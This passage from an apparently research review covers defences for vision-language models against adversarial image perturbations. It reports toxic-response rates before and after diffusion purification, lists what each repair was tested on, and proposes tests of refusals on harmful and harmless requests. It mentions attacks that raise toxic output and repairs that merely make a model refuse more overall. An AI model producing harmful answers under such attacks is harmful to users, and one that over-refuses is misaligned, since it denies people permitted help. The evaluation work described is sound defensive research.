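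| Model | Clean image | Attacked, 32/255 | Attacked, then purified |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | 29.9% | 70.6% | 33.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 43.6% | 62.5% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 16.0% | 53.7% | 13.6% |

These figures are for 50 diffusion steps. The noise training seems to matter for MiniGPT-4. Without it, purified images still produced 45.5% toxic responses, compared with 34.8% for a clean image. It mattered less for LLaVA. After ordinary VLGuard training, purification reduced LLaVA's rate from 70.4% to 51.1%, close to the 50.3% for clean images. Purification removed most of the attack's effect on LLaVA under either kind of training, and Robust-VLGuard lowered the rate that remained after purification.

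DiffPure-VLM also has the drawbacks of a filter. Its diffusion model works on images of 256 by 256 pixels, so a photograph 1,024 pixels wide loses small print along with three quarters of its resolution in each direction. The researchers report no tests against attacks optimised to survive purification.

### Testing a repair on refusals

The studies leave a gap in the same place.

| Repair | What the researchers measured | Harmful requests | Harmless requests that sound risky |
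|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Classification | None | None |
| CSR | Classification, outlining objects, captions, questions | None | None |
| TeCoA and FARE | Classification, captions, questions, harmful answers | 40 | None |
| R-Adapt | Classification, image search, captions, questions | None | None |
| Robust-VLGuard and DiffPure-VLM | Toxic wording, questions | 1,200 prompts that invite toxic text | None |

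A model that recognises a bottle of bleach in a perturbed image may still explain how much to give a child. Showing that its refusals are also robust requires testing them on both harmful and harmless requests.

Evaluations need both harmful and harmless requests because a repair can raise refusals of harmful requests just by making the model stricter overall, as a blank canvas did in Qwen3-VL-2B. Reporting only the refusal rate for harmful requests would make this look like a success.

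A fuller test would measure refusals of both kinds of request on clean pictures, on pictures with ordinary blur or compression, and on pictures from an attack designed with the repair in mind. It would also check that the model can still read small text. Repeating the crossed test afterwards would show whether the effect of detail has shrunk while the effect of meaning has remained.

The crossed test matters most for filters, because a filter can make refusals worse in a model that relies on fine detail. If safety fine-tuning has taught a model to refuse sharp images, blurring its input removes that cue without teaching it to judge the scene, so the model may answer harmful requests that it used to refuse. To avoid this, the developer would have to apply the same filter during safety fine-tuning, so that the model learns to refuse without that cue.
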